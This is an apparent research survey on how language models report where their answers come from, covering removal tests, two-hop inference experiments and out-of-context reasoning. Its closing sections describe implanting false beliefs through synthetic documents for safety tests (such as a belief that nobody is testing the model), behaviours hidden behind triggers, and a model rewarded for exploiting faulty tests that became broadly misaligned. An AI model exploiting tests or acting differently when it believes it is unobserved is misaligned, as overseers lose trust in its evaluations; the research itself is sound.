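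After a paper is removed from the prompt, a model can still use what it remembers of it from training. Zyskind (2026) ran into this problem in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, which gave models a list of papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a research question. The models often hedged about questions that were still open, and Zyskind suspected that the most closely related paper was responsible. Replacing it with a less relevant one reduced the share of hedged answers by 47 percentage points when the model didn't remember the paper from training, but by only 14 points when it did. Some answers named the missing paper anyway, and 81% of those hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

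An experimenter can recreate the hard cases by fine-tuning a copy on Brenwick's home town and then putting the sentence in its prompt. If this copy still answers "Tarsholm" after the sentence is removed, the sentence was non-influential. The copy shouldn't credit the sentence under the removal test, but Afendulev and colleagues expected "document" when a document stated a fact the model already knew. The wording of the source question therefore matters, because "Would you have given this answer without the document?" has a definite answer here, while "Where did your answer come from?" may not.

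Familiarity can also affect how well a model reasons. *MemoReason* tested nine models on the same reasoning questions about real documents and fictional versions of them, and all nine did worse on the fictional ones, by up to 15.7%. A model that reasons less well about invented people may also report its sources less well, so its score on invented facts may not hold for familiar ones.

### Dependence and process

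Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the difficulty with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, and vice versa. Removing one throw at a time therefore suggests that neither rock had any effect. In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still shatter without it because Billy's rock is right behind.

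The fine-tuned copy with the sentence in its prompt might combine what it reads with what it remembers, or it might read the answer and never retrieve the memory. In the second case, "from the document" would truly describe how it produced the answer, but the removal test would count it as a false attribution. Mueller, writing about the parts inside a network, advises adding causes as well as removing them, and trying combinations. For Brenwick, that means testing the model with both sources, with each one alone and with neither. If the model answers correctly with either source alone and fails when it has neither, the answer was overdetermined. The four results still can't show which source the model used when it had both.

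Zhou and colleagues state that their labels measure whether the answer depends on the information, not the model's internal process. Information can strengthen an answer without changing it, and it can also change an answer without being adopted, as when a bad suggestion leads the model to recheck its reasoning and correct a mistake. Zhou and colleagues classify such a suggestion as non-influential, whereas Cheah and colleagues count any change in the decision as influence.

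The label also describes what the model usually does, whereas a source report is about one reply. In one of the apparent false attributions, the model gave the same answer in three of its four unaided attempts, so the test labelled a search result as non-influential. But the model's reasoning in the reply being judged showed that it hadn't recognised the phrase "Quality Vandal" and had followed the search result, so its report may well have been right.

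### Removing something from training

An experimenter can delete a sentence from a prompt in a second, but nobody can cleanly delete a document from a trained model. The closest equivalent is to train a second model without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the effect of a training document $x$ as

$$
\mathrm{mem}(x) = \overline{M}_{\text{with } x} - \overline{M}_{\text{without } x}
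$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the average accuracy with which models predict each next token of $x$. They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was thus in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of 300.

One notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models predicted it far better if they had trained on it. An article about stock options scored only 0.036 because the training data contained many near-duplicates of it. Meeus and colleagues also found that near-duplicates weaken the effect of training on any one copy. As in the example of the two rocks, removing one copy changes little when the others remain.

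Far fewer models can be enough. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private information, splits the data in half and trains one model on each half, so each model lacks what the other has seen. The comparison is unbiased, but a single pair is noisy because the result also depends on how the data happened to be split and on randomness in training. That noise should matter less for Brenwick, since a model that has never read about her has almost no chance of saying "Tarsholm".

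Wei and colleagues trained two models that differ only in the texts inserted into one model's training data. Comparing them shows the effect of removing all the inserted texts at once, but the insertions might affect each other. The researchers trained three more models, each with only one of the three categories of inserted text, to check for this interference.

Even with a perfectly matched pair, the two kinds of removal differ. After deleting a sentence from the prompt, an experimenter can retest the same model that made the source report, whereas withholding a training document produces a different model with different weights.

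## Two-step questions: facts that follow from premises but were never stated

To test reports of inference, an experimenter has to make sure that the model was given the premises but never the conclusion. When the premises are in the prompt, as with the copy that reads about Brenwick and Ferrand, this takes two sentences. When they are in the training documents, the model may be unable to answer unless it writes out its reasoning. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found this with invented married couples. It didn't ask for source reports, but its results help show when "I worked it out" is the right report and when there are no correct answers to ask about.

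### Russ, Hay and Showing

In one training example, a user asks who Russ is married to, and the reply is "Russ is married to Hay". In another, the user asks where Hay was born, and the reply is "Hay was born in Showing". Showing is a city; the researchers picked single-token names. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

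Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each made up of two people and a city. For each triplet, they wrote one question about each premise and two versions of the question about the conclusion, one with a direct answer and one with a chain of thought. They reworded each of these 30 times using fixed templates. The training data included all the questions for 450 "demonstrated" triplets but only the premise questions for the other 243 "undemonstrated" triplets, for a total of 68,580 examples.

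The 450 demonstrated triplets encourage the model to learn how to combine facts. They can't be used to test inference, because the model has read each of their conclusions 60 times and could recall it. If Russ is in the undemonstrated group, no training example mentions both Russ and Showing. A model that reliably answers questions about that group must have combined the premises.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual premises and did well on the held-out questions when they could write a chain of thought. When they had to answer directly, all four were at chance, and Llama got none right.

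A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge. It might assign slightly more probability to Showing than to the other cities, but not enough to put it first. To check for this, the researchers compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The shuffled answers are also cities from the test, so a model that has only learned to name a city will do equally well on both. This guards against the kind of leak that spoiled the event split in *FictionalQA*. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training.

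### Moving the premises

The result changes with the location of the premises:

| Where the model met the premises | Direct answers | What could explain a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | Chance level | Combining the premises |
| The same fine-tuning document | Above chance | Combining them, or a learned link between Russ and Showing |
| The prompt | Above chance | Combining them, or picking a city from the prompt |
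| One in fine-tuning, one in original training | About 20% correct | Combining them, or guessing a likely answer |

In the same-document setting, a training document reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." "Russ" is in the context when the model learns to predict "Showing", so the model can learn to associate the two names without using the marriage. A correct answer might then be closer to recall than to inference, and "I remember this from training" would be a reasonable report.

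The researchers also put facts about other couples between the two premises. With three extra couples, Llama still scored above chance. With ten, its accuracy fell to chance, though its loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. A document with three extra couples names four cities, so a model that remembers only which names appeared together would be right about a quarter of the time. If a model's wrong answers are mostly other cities from the same document, it may be remembering the document and not who married whom.

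In the prompt setting, the researchers used no fine-tuning. They put the two premises in the prompt in random order, along with facts about ten other triplets, so Showing was one of eleven cities.

The researchers added the last setting in a later version of the work. They fine-tuned Llama on facts linking invented people to real things, such as the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works, and asked which city that bridge is in. The model had to supply the bridge's location from its original training. The researchers had concluded in the 2024 version that models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. They dropped that broad claim after the model answered about a fifth of these questions correctly.

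The full label for such an answer is "inferred from one fact learned in fine-tuning and one learned earlier". A model could also guess a famous city, so the experimenter should ask the same question about an invented person who appears nowhere in the training data.

### Whether newer models still fail

The failure persists with one invented fact and one real one, at least in fairly small models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reran that setting with 1,380 questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When the question named the real thing directly, they scored 67% and 66%, so most of the failures came from combining the two facts. In a related test, Shi taught models changed facts about real entities. Going from 7 billion to 14 billion weights raised accuracy on two-hop questions only from 30% to 38%. None of these tests used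 two invented facts, so they don't show whether a newer model would still be at chance on Russ and Showing.

Much larger models do better on real facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. The paper gives detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which knew every individual fact but correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory. One such question is in what year the director of *Jaws* was born. When questions needed four or more steps, these models answered at most 12% correctly.

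These scores may overstate how often the models combined facts, because training text could have stated some conclusions outright. Detkov and colleagues removed questions whose first and last entities have a direct link in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but a web page can mention both entities even if Wikidata doesn't link them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter filter that dropped a question if its first and last entities appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 questions. The best models could still combine about 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the middle entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, so an average over both kinds of question would be a poor estimate for either.

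Models combine premises far more easily when the premises are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 chains of similar facts, and all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. An experimenter can therefore get many inferred answers from such models without written reasoning. Accuracy also depends on the kind of premise. When the prompt described a random network of two-letter labels, the same models named a direct neighbour of a given label 99% to 100% of the time, but a label exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

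Some models can't do even the simple version of a two-step question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and paired each person with someone else born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would score 33.3%. The largest standard models scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

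### What the model has to practise

The failure on the 243 triplets may have come partly from how the experiment divided the facts. Hay's birthplace appeared in training only as the answer to a question about Hay, never as the second step of a longer question.

Whether a fact has served as the second step of a question in training seems to matter a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on random facts and some two-hop questions. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. Otherwise they stayed near chance, although they knew both facts. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same failure when particular facts were kept out of the second position, even if the model had been trained to use them in the first.

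Zhang and colleagues trace this to the order of the model's layers. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers just pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, so the upper layers have to retrieve the second, which they have never learned to do. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found further evidence for this account. They trained small models on up to 250,000 invented profiles and estimated how much information the models stored. The models seemed to need to store each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once when they used a chain of thought.

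This suggests a way to get direct answers from separate training documents. Suppose Hay also employs an invented person called Mira. The training data can then include "Where was Mira's employer born?", with the answer "Showing", and a question about the employer of Russ's spouse. Training then uses each premise in the same step as the test question does, but still no document mentions Russ and Showing together. Johnston and colleagues' results fit the prediction that a model can answer a question like the one about Russ after this kind of practice. But their largest model had only 15 million weights, and fine-tuning a large model may work differently.

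Researchers have also changed the training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small models recover the ability to answer two-step questions if the training data includes trivial examples that map an entity to itself. Shi added a term to the training loss that makes a phrase such as "the bridge where Zara works" produce nearly the same internal state as the bridge's own name. This raised the scores from 17% to 49% for Llama and from 11% to 41% for Qwen. With 1,380 questions, Llama would give about 680 correct answers for an experimenter to ask about, up from about 235. However, the altered training might also affect how the model reports its sources, so the result might not hold for a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

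A model's architecture can also matter. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a standard model with looped models, which process the question twice using the same layers. The standard model answered almost no questions whose middle entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Two of the looped designs answered almost all of them when trained only to predict answers. When one of these two was trained on every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model needs written reasoning, and should measure its accuracy without it before deciding how to label the model's answers.

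### Written reasoning and the "inferred" label

A chain of thought restores the correct answers, but it makes the source question much easier. In the training format used by Balesni and colleagues, the model writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." If the next question asks where the answer came from, the context already contains both premises and the conclusion. Someone who knew nothing about the model's training could conclude from that sentence that the model had worked out the answer. The test would then measure how well the model can read its own text, as the word-pair test did.

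Written reasoning makes the label more certain if the model does no better than chance without it, because the written steps were then necessary for the correct answer. A newer model that can answer half the questions directly may have had the answer before it started writing. To check, the experimenter can ask each question several times with reasoning switched off, then score separately the answers that needed written reasoning.

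The experimenter can check whether a report depends only on the visible text by changing that text before asking for the source. For example, the experimenter could replace the sentence about Hay with "I remember reading that Russ's spouse was born in Showing." If the model reports that it remembered the answer, it is relying on the transcript. Deleting the reasoning is less useful, because a model that can't combine the premises without writing out the steps would have no way to tell how the answer "Showing" was reached from the question about Russ.

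The wording of the question can also reveal the correct label. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" looks like it requires inference, so a model could report inference whenever it sees a question of this form. The demonstrated triplets partly address this because their questions use the same wording, but the model has read their conclusions. However, the model has also read their premises, so it could have either recalled or inferred those answers.

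A third group of triplets would provide a cleaner test. For these, the training documents would state that Russ's spouse was born in Showing but never name the spouse or give the premises. The question would be the same, but "I remember it" would be the only correct report. If a model reports inference as often for this group as for the undemonstrated one, it is probably responding to the form of the question.

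The reply options "from training" and "from my own reasoning" are both partly true of an answer about Russ's spouse, because that answer uses two remembered facts and one inference. A better question is "Did you read where Russ's spouse was born, or did you combine other facts?" This question has one correct answer for each group except the demonstrated one.

### Leaks and how to test for them

The most damaging leak is a training document that states the conclusion. Balesni and colleagues avoided it by using fixed templates, but a language model asked to write varied documents about Hay might add that her husband Russ has never visited Showing. The model can't do this if it is given only one premise at a time. Searching for documents that contain both "Hay" and "Showing" can catch any remaining leaks, though this is harder because both names are also ordinary words. The search should cover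 whole documents, because the conclusion may be spread over several sentences.

A model can also guess correctly if there are few possible answers. If the invented couples were born in only three cities, a model would be right a third of the time without using either premise. Shuffling the answers, as Balesni and colleagues did, estimates the score of a model that had learned only which cities are common. The experimenter can also leave out the person and ask only "In which city was the spouse born?" Yang and colleagues used this kind of check to exclude questions that a model could answer without the first entity.

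The model may also skip the first premise. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might give the correct answer, the United States, without working out the year, because it associates Johansson with that country. They estimate that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset allowed shortcuts.

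When the premises are in the prompt, deleting one directly tests whether the model needs it to answer. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with three recent models on MuSiQue, a standard set of questions that take two to four steps. Among questions the models had answered correctly, deleting a supposedly necessary fact stopped them from answering correctly only 27.4% of the time. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy.

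Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions with invented names and added facts that lead to a wrong answer. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript now in the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one now in the West Museum. Without the nephew, a model could say where the son's manuscript is by naming the only museum in the text. On the rebuilt questions, deleting a fact prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time. The Brenwick prompt could do the same by mentioning a second painter who grew up in another town.

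An entity's name can hint at its link to another entity even when no document states that link. For example, the name "University of Washington" suggests which country the university is in. Detkov and colleagues excluded questions in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity in the chain. Invented names can also give away facts, as the nationality-matched names in *Hubble* do, so the experimenter should draw them independently of the facts. To test an existing set, the experimenter can shuffle the names at random, retrain the model, and see whether accuracy drops.

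Training on one premise only can catch several of these leaks at once. It is the equivalent of Bauer and San Souci's one-premise condition for six-year-olds. The experimenter compares four kinds of exposure: both premises, the first only, the second only, and neither. If $A_{12}$, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_0$ are the corresponding shares of correct answers, then the share of correct answers that needed both premises is at least

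$$
\frac{A_{12} - A_1 - A_2 + A_0}{A_{12}}
$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with both premises, 8 with only the first, 12 with only the second and 5 with neither. If we assume that it could also answer those 5 with either premise alone, then at most 8 + 12 − 5 = 15 questions can be answered without both premises. At least 45 of the 60 correct answers, or 75%, therefore required both. A grader who marked "I worked it out" as correct for all 60 could be wrong about up to 15.

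Because the triplets are independent, the experimenter can make these comparisons with one model instead of four, by randomly assigning each triplet to a type of exposure and fine-tuning on the whole mixture. This gives the average rates but doesn't identify which answers had a shortcut. To find those, the experimenter has to repeat the training with the assignments rotated, then drop any question the model can answer without both premises.

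## Conclusions drawn from scattered training examples

Two premises are enough to establish where Russ's spouse was born. Other conclusions depend on hundreds of clues, and a model may reach them during training, before anyone asks the question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on thousands of examples that pointed to a hidden fact without stating it, then asked for the fact without allowing written reasoning. They didn't ask the models where their answers came from, and it is hard to say what the correct reply would have been.

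### City 50337

In one task, names such as "City 50337" stand for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. In one training example, the question is how far Santiago is from City 50337, and the answer is "11,800 kilometers". Other examples are about compass directions. The researchers compared each hidden place with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby town. They also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, so that the model couldn't match the distances to ones it had memorised in its original training. With five phrasings of each question and a few comparisons among the hidden places, there were 5,045 examples per place, or 25,225 in total.

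The experiment used ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, each trained with different code numbers for the cities. When asked which city a number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only the list of five cities, and not their numbers, would average 20%. The models could also use what they had learned to answer questions about food, which no training example mentioned. Given five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, they assigned 57% probability to the one eaten in the hidden city's country.

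The cities are real, so the models' existing preferences affected the answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only famous cities. A preference for famous cities can't explain why a model answers "Paris" for one random number and "Lagos" for another, but it means the distances alone didn't produce the answer.

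Anyone who adds a source question to this task should also change the system prompt. In both training and testing, the prompt said that the model worked for a GPS company and had access to a database of city codes and real names. A model could therefore reply "I looked it up in the database", which would be consistent with the prompt but false.

### Nineteen functions and some coins

In another task, the model learns 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. Most examples are short Python programs that print a function's output for one input. If the function divides by three and rounds down, the program prints 6 for the input 19. After training GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples, the researchers asked it to write each function's definition. Choosing among the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. The model defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed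 no sign that it could define $x + 5$. It often answered $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead, so it had probably learned that the function adds a small number. In a separate run, the models could also define less familiar functions such as $x + 883$, so familiarity doesn't explain the successes.

Treutlein and colleagues then put up to 200 of the relevant examples in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. On the city task, it did no better than the baseline. They argue that if a model can't identify the city with the clues in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to identify it by recalling the clues and combining them just before it answers. The fine-tuned model more likely learned the city's identity during fine-tuning.

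This argument is weaker for the functions, where examples in the prompt did help, though less than fine-tuning. It also depends on the model being bad at drawing conclusions from examples in its prompt. But in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at inferring facts that follow logically from others when it had the whole training set in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on it. If a newer model could also identify a city from 200 distances in the prompt, the comparison would no longer show when a fine-tuned copy had reached its conclusion.

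A task with biased coins provides better evidence about when models combine what they learn from separate examples. Each training example depends on a single flip, and telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. All the models favoured the answer "80%", but those trained on the 80% coins favoured it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of that preference which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. Recalling a handful of flips when asked couldn't have produced this difference, so the evidence must have accumulated in the weights during training.

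### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had earlier tested whether a model could learn a behaviour from a description of it. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then asked a model a question in English, told it to reply as Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German.

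Varied wording mattered more than repetition. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved like the right chatbot at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the increase to noise in the grading. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it did so 17% of the time. An exposure record should therefore include the number of distinct wordings as well as the number of exposures, which was 300 in both cases.

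When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best score was 9%. Even the smallest models learned to recall a description, which was much easier than acting on it. A model that replies in English when acting as Pangolin may therefore still be able to report correctly what it read about Pangolin.

Paraphrases can also leak the conclusion. A language model wrote the paraphrases for this experiment, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the researchers checked by hand that none included an example of the behaviour. Chaudhry and colleagues had this kind of leak in one of their comparison methods, which used a language model to write extra training text based on the whole training set. The extra text improved answers to some reversed facts, probably because it contained the test questions.

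Berglund and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the descriptions of Pangolin from the training data. They rewarded copies of LLaMA-7B for writing positive film reviews as Pangolin, and gave a much larger reward for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. Copies trained on the descriptions were soon writing 88% of their reviews in German, while copies trained without them never discovered the larger reward. But after the reward training, the first group also tended to use German when the prompt named a different chatbot. If such a model said it used German because it had read about Pangolin, it would be right about how the habit began, but the habit would no longer depend on the description.

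### From behaviour back to a name

Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other invented chatbots. They then showed it a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time.

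However, it also answered "Pangolin" 49% of the time when it had no earlier replies to use. If it would have given those answers anyway, then 49 of every 84 correct answers, or 58%, didn't depend on the German text. The method also failed for the other two chatbots, one that always answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly and one that uses words that begin with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

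In a second experiment, the prompt contained no evidence. After training GPT-4o on the descriptions, the researchers trained it in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. During the first five rounds, it gave the name Axolotl, the chatbot whose description matched these replies, more often than before the rounds began. In the last two, it gave the name less often than before the rounds began, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions.

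Imran and colleagues suggest two ways a model could name a chatbot from its behaviour. It could identify the behaviour and then recall which chatbot behaves that way, or training could have linked the two so closely that the behaviour directly triggers the name. Only the two-step process would let the model answer which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the one that did is named after an amphibian. The explanation "I worked it out" fits the two-step process much better than a direct association.

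### Two questions instead of one

No document stated that City 50337 is Paris, so by the definitions used so far the answer is an inference. But if the model reached that conclusion during training, it may now retrieve it as it would a stated fact. Evans (2026) writes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that the reasoning may happen as the model answers, or that part of it may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. Evans adds that researchers often can't be sure whether a model is reasoning or has memorised the response.

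Psychologists face the same uncertainty about people. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* (2021), Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues taught students facts about pairs of men, for example that both lived in New York and that one took his holidays at the beach. They then tested whether students would choose the beach for the other man too. Later, they asked whether students had seen each pairing in training, in the test, in both or in neither. The other man and the beach had appeared together only in the test, so the researchers call the answer "both" a false memory of the source. But they point out that a student might have thought of the pairing during training and later mistaken that thought for something on the screen.

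Some psychologists have used response times to work out when people combine separate facts into a conclusion. If someone gives an inferred answer as quickly as a learned one, they may have drawn the inference before they were asked. This method doesn't help with a standard language model, which does about the same amount of computation for each token whether retrieving one fact or combining several. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) describes a similar contrast in the brain. One pathway keeps experiences separate, so finding a pattern means retrieving them one by one. The other stores related experiences in overlapping form, which captures the pattern during learning. Fine-tuning resembles the second pathway because every example adjusts the same weights.

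One way to label the answers is by what the documents stated. The source question is then "Did any text you read state that City 50337 is Paris?", and the exposure record supplies the correct reply. The alternative is to label them by what the model does when it answers, in which case the question is "Are you working this out now, or had you already learned it?" The exposure record can't settle that, because it doesn't show when the model combined the clues. The two questions give different patterns of replies:

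| What the model read | Did a text state it? | Is the model working it out now? |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents that name the city | Yes | No |
| Training documents with only distances | No | Probably not |
| Only distances, in the prompt | No | Yes |

If a model trained on the distances has to choose between "training" and "my own reasoning", the correct choice depends on what the experimenter means by each. "My own reasoning" is correct if it means that no text stated the answer, and "training" is correct if it means that the model already had the answer stored. Asking separately whether any text stated the answer and whether the model already had it stored avoids marking a sensible reply as wrong.

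When training documents disagree, a model may have to infer which of the stated answers to give. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used two invented news sources that described the same chatbots differently. For some of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no named source, which always or usually matched one source's account. For the remaining chatbots, GPT-3 gave the more reliable source's description at least 92% of the time. Each of those answers appeared in a document, but no document stated which source to believe. If GPT-3 explained such an answer with "I read it", that would be true but would leave out the inference it used to choose between the sources.

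### A fixed shift in the activations

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what this kind of training changes inside a model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. They restricted the add-on to one layer and compared its contributions to the activations on a training example with those on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single direction, so the add-on did little more than shift the activations by a fixed vector.

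The researchers then dispensed with the add-on and trained a vector directly. For the city and function tasks, they added it only where the code name appeared:

$$
h'_t =
\begin{cases}
h_t + v & \text{if token } t \text{ belongs to the code name}\\
h_t & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's output at token $t$, and $v$ is the same for every question. This worked at least as well as LoRA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, for example, which it uses to answer many kinds of questions about the city. Training finds a shift that makes the code name activate that representation, because doing so improves the predicted distances. The model can then answer questions about the country and the food without further training.

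If this is right, most of the inference happened during training, which adjusted $v$ until the model predicted the distances well, much as one fits a line to points. When the model later answers "Tokyo", it treats the code name as another name for Tokyo and doesn't go back over the evidence, so "inference" poorly describes what it is doing at that point. The food question may be different, because the model might still have to infer the country from the city and then a dish from the country.

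There are several reasons to be cautious about this account. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, the city and function tasks failed almost completely, so the simple mechanism comes from a restricted form of training. They also appear to have hidden one city or function at a time, whereas a model that learns five code names at once would need a different shift for each. The learned vectors didn't resemble the difference between the activations for the real concept and those for the code name, which was the obvious candidate, and repeating the training produced different vectors. The words most closely associated with the vector for Tokyo included "engender" and "URI", which have no apparent connection to Japan.

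A similar shift can make a model describe its own training correctly. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned one model to make risky choices and another to write insecure code, without telling either what it was learning. In one test question, they told the first model that it had been trained to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. Adding a single vector was enough to make the first model describe itself correctly every time and the second 87% of the time. The vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the models don't seem to be using a general ability to inspect past training. A vector that pushes the model towards risk could produce both the risky choices and the word "risk", so a correct description of the training is weak evidence that the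 model remembers it.

It isn't clear how far this extends to behaviour that depends on a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a 2026 paper, cites Wang and colleagues as showing that such effects weaken when a behaviour is hidden behind a trigger. But in their test both LoRA and the vector failed, and they say the result doesn't show whether a vector is too simple for some tasks.

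### The best reply

For City 50337, the most accurate short reply is probably "I learned this in training, but nothing I read stated it." The first half is true whether the model stored the conclusion or only the clues, and the exposure record confirms the second half. If the model said it had just worked out the answer, it would be going beyond the evidence. An experimenter should therefore score the question about what was stated, but score the question about present reasoning only if there is separate evidence of when the model reached its conclusion.

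However, a model may be unable to determine whether any text stated its conclusion. If a few documents stating that City 50337 is Paris would change the model in the same way as thousands of distances, the change would carry no information about which of the two it was trained on. An experimenter could test this by training a model on distances for many code names and adding documents that name the city for a random half of them. The wording of the question "Did any text state this?" would not reveal which half a code name was in, and the experimenter would know the correct answer even when the model could have learned the city either way. Explicit statements would probably make the model more confident, so the comparison should use code names that it identifies equally reliably in both halves. If its answers about those were no better than chance, the model would seem to have retained the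 city but not whether a document had named it.

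## Training a model to present prompt facts as its own knowledge

Researchers can also produce false source reports on purpose. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to present a fact from its prompt as prior knowledge. They wanted a way to give models false beliefs for safety tests with few resources, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. They weren't studying source reports, but anyone can check when their model misreports a source, because the false fact was in the prompt and not in the training data. Their method builds on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents that treat an invented fact as true.

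### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic documents to implant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, a language model was given a long description of a world in which the fact was true. It listed types of document that might exist there, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised documents of each type. Llama trained on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. That is far more than *FictionalQA* has for each event, but Slocum and colleagues were mostly trying to overturn things the model already knew. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough for the false belief to appear.

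They use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and they measured it in three ways:

- **Use in related tasks.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
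- **Internal representation.** They trained probes on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, then checked how the probes classified the implanted fact.

On related tasks, a persuasive system prompt worked about as well as the documents. The ordinary probes also classified most facts as true whichever method the researchers used. When challenged, however, prompted models often abandoned the fact, while fine-tuned models usually defended it unless it was as absurd as gravity following an inverse cube law. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted false facts from true ones, detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Like those, a fact about Oda Brenwick contradicts nothing the model knows, so it should be one of the easier facts to implant.

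A belief can pass such tests and still be shallow in some other way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting faulty tests is acceptable behaviour. The model defended this view when questioned, in related tasks and in debates. They then rewarded it for exploiting faulty tests, hoping that the belief would stop it from becoming more broadly misaligned. It became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Stating the same view in the prompt during the reward training did prevent the broader misalignment.

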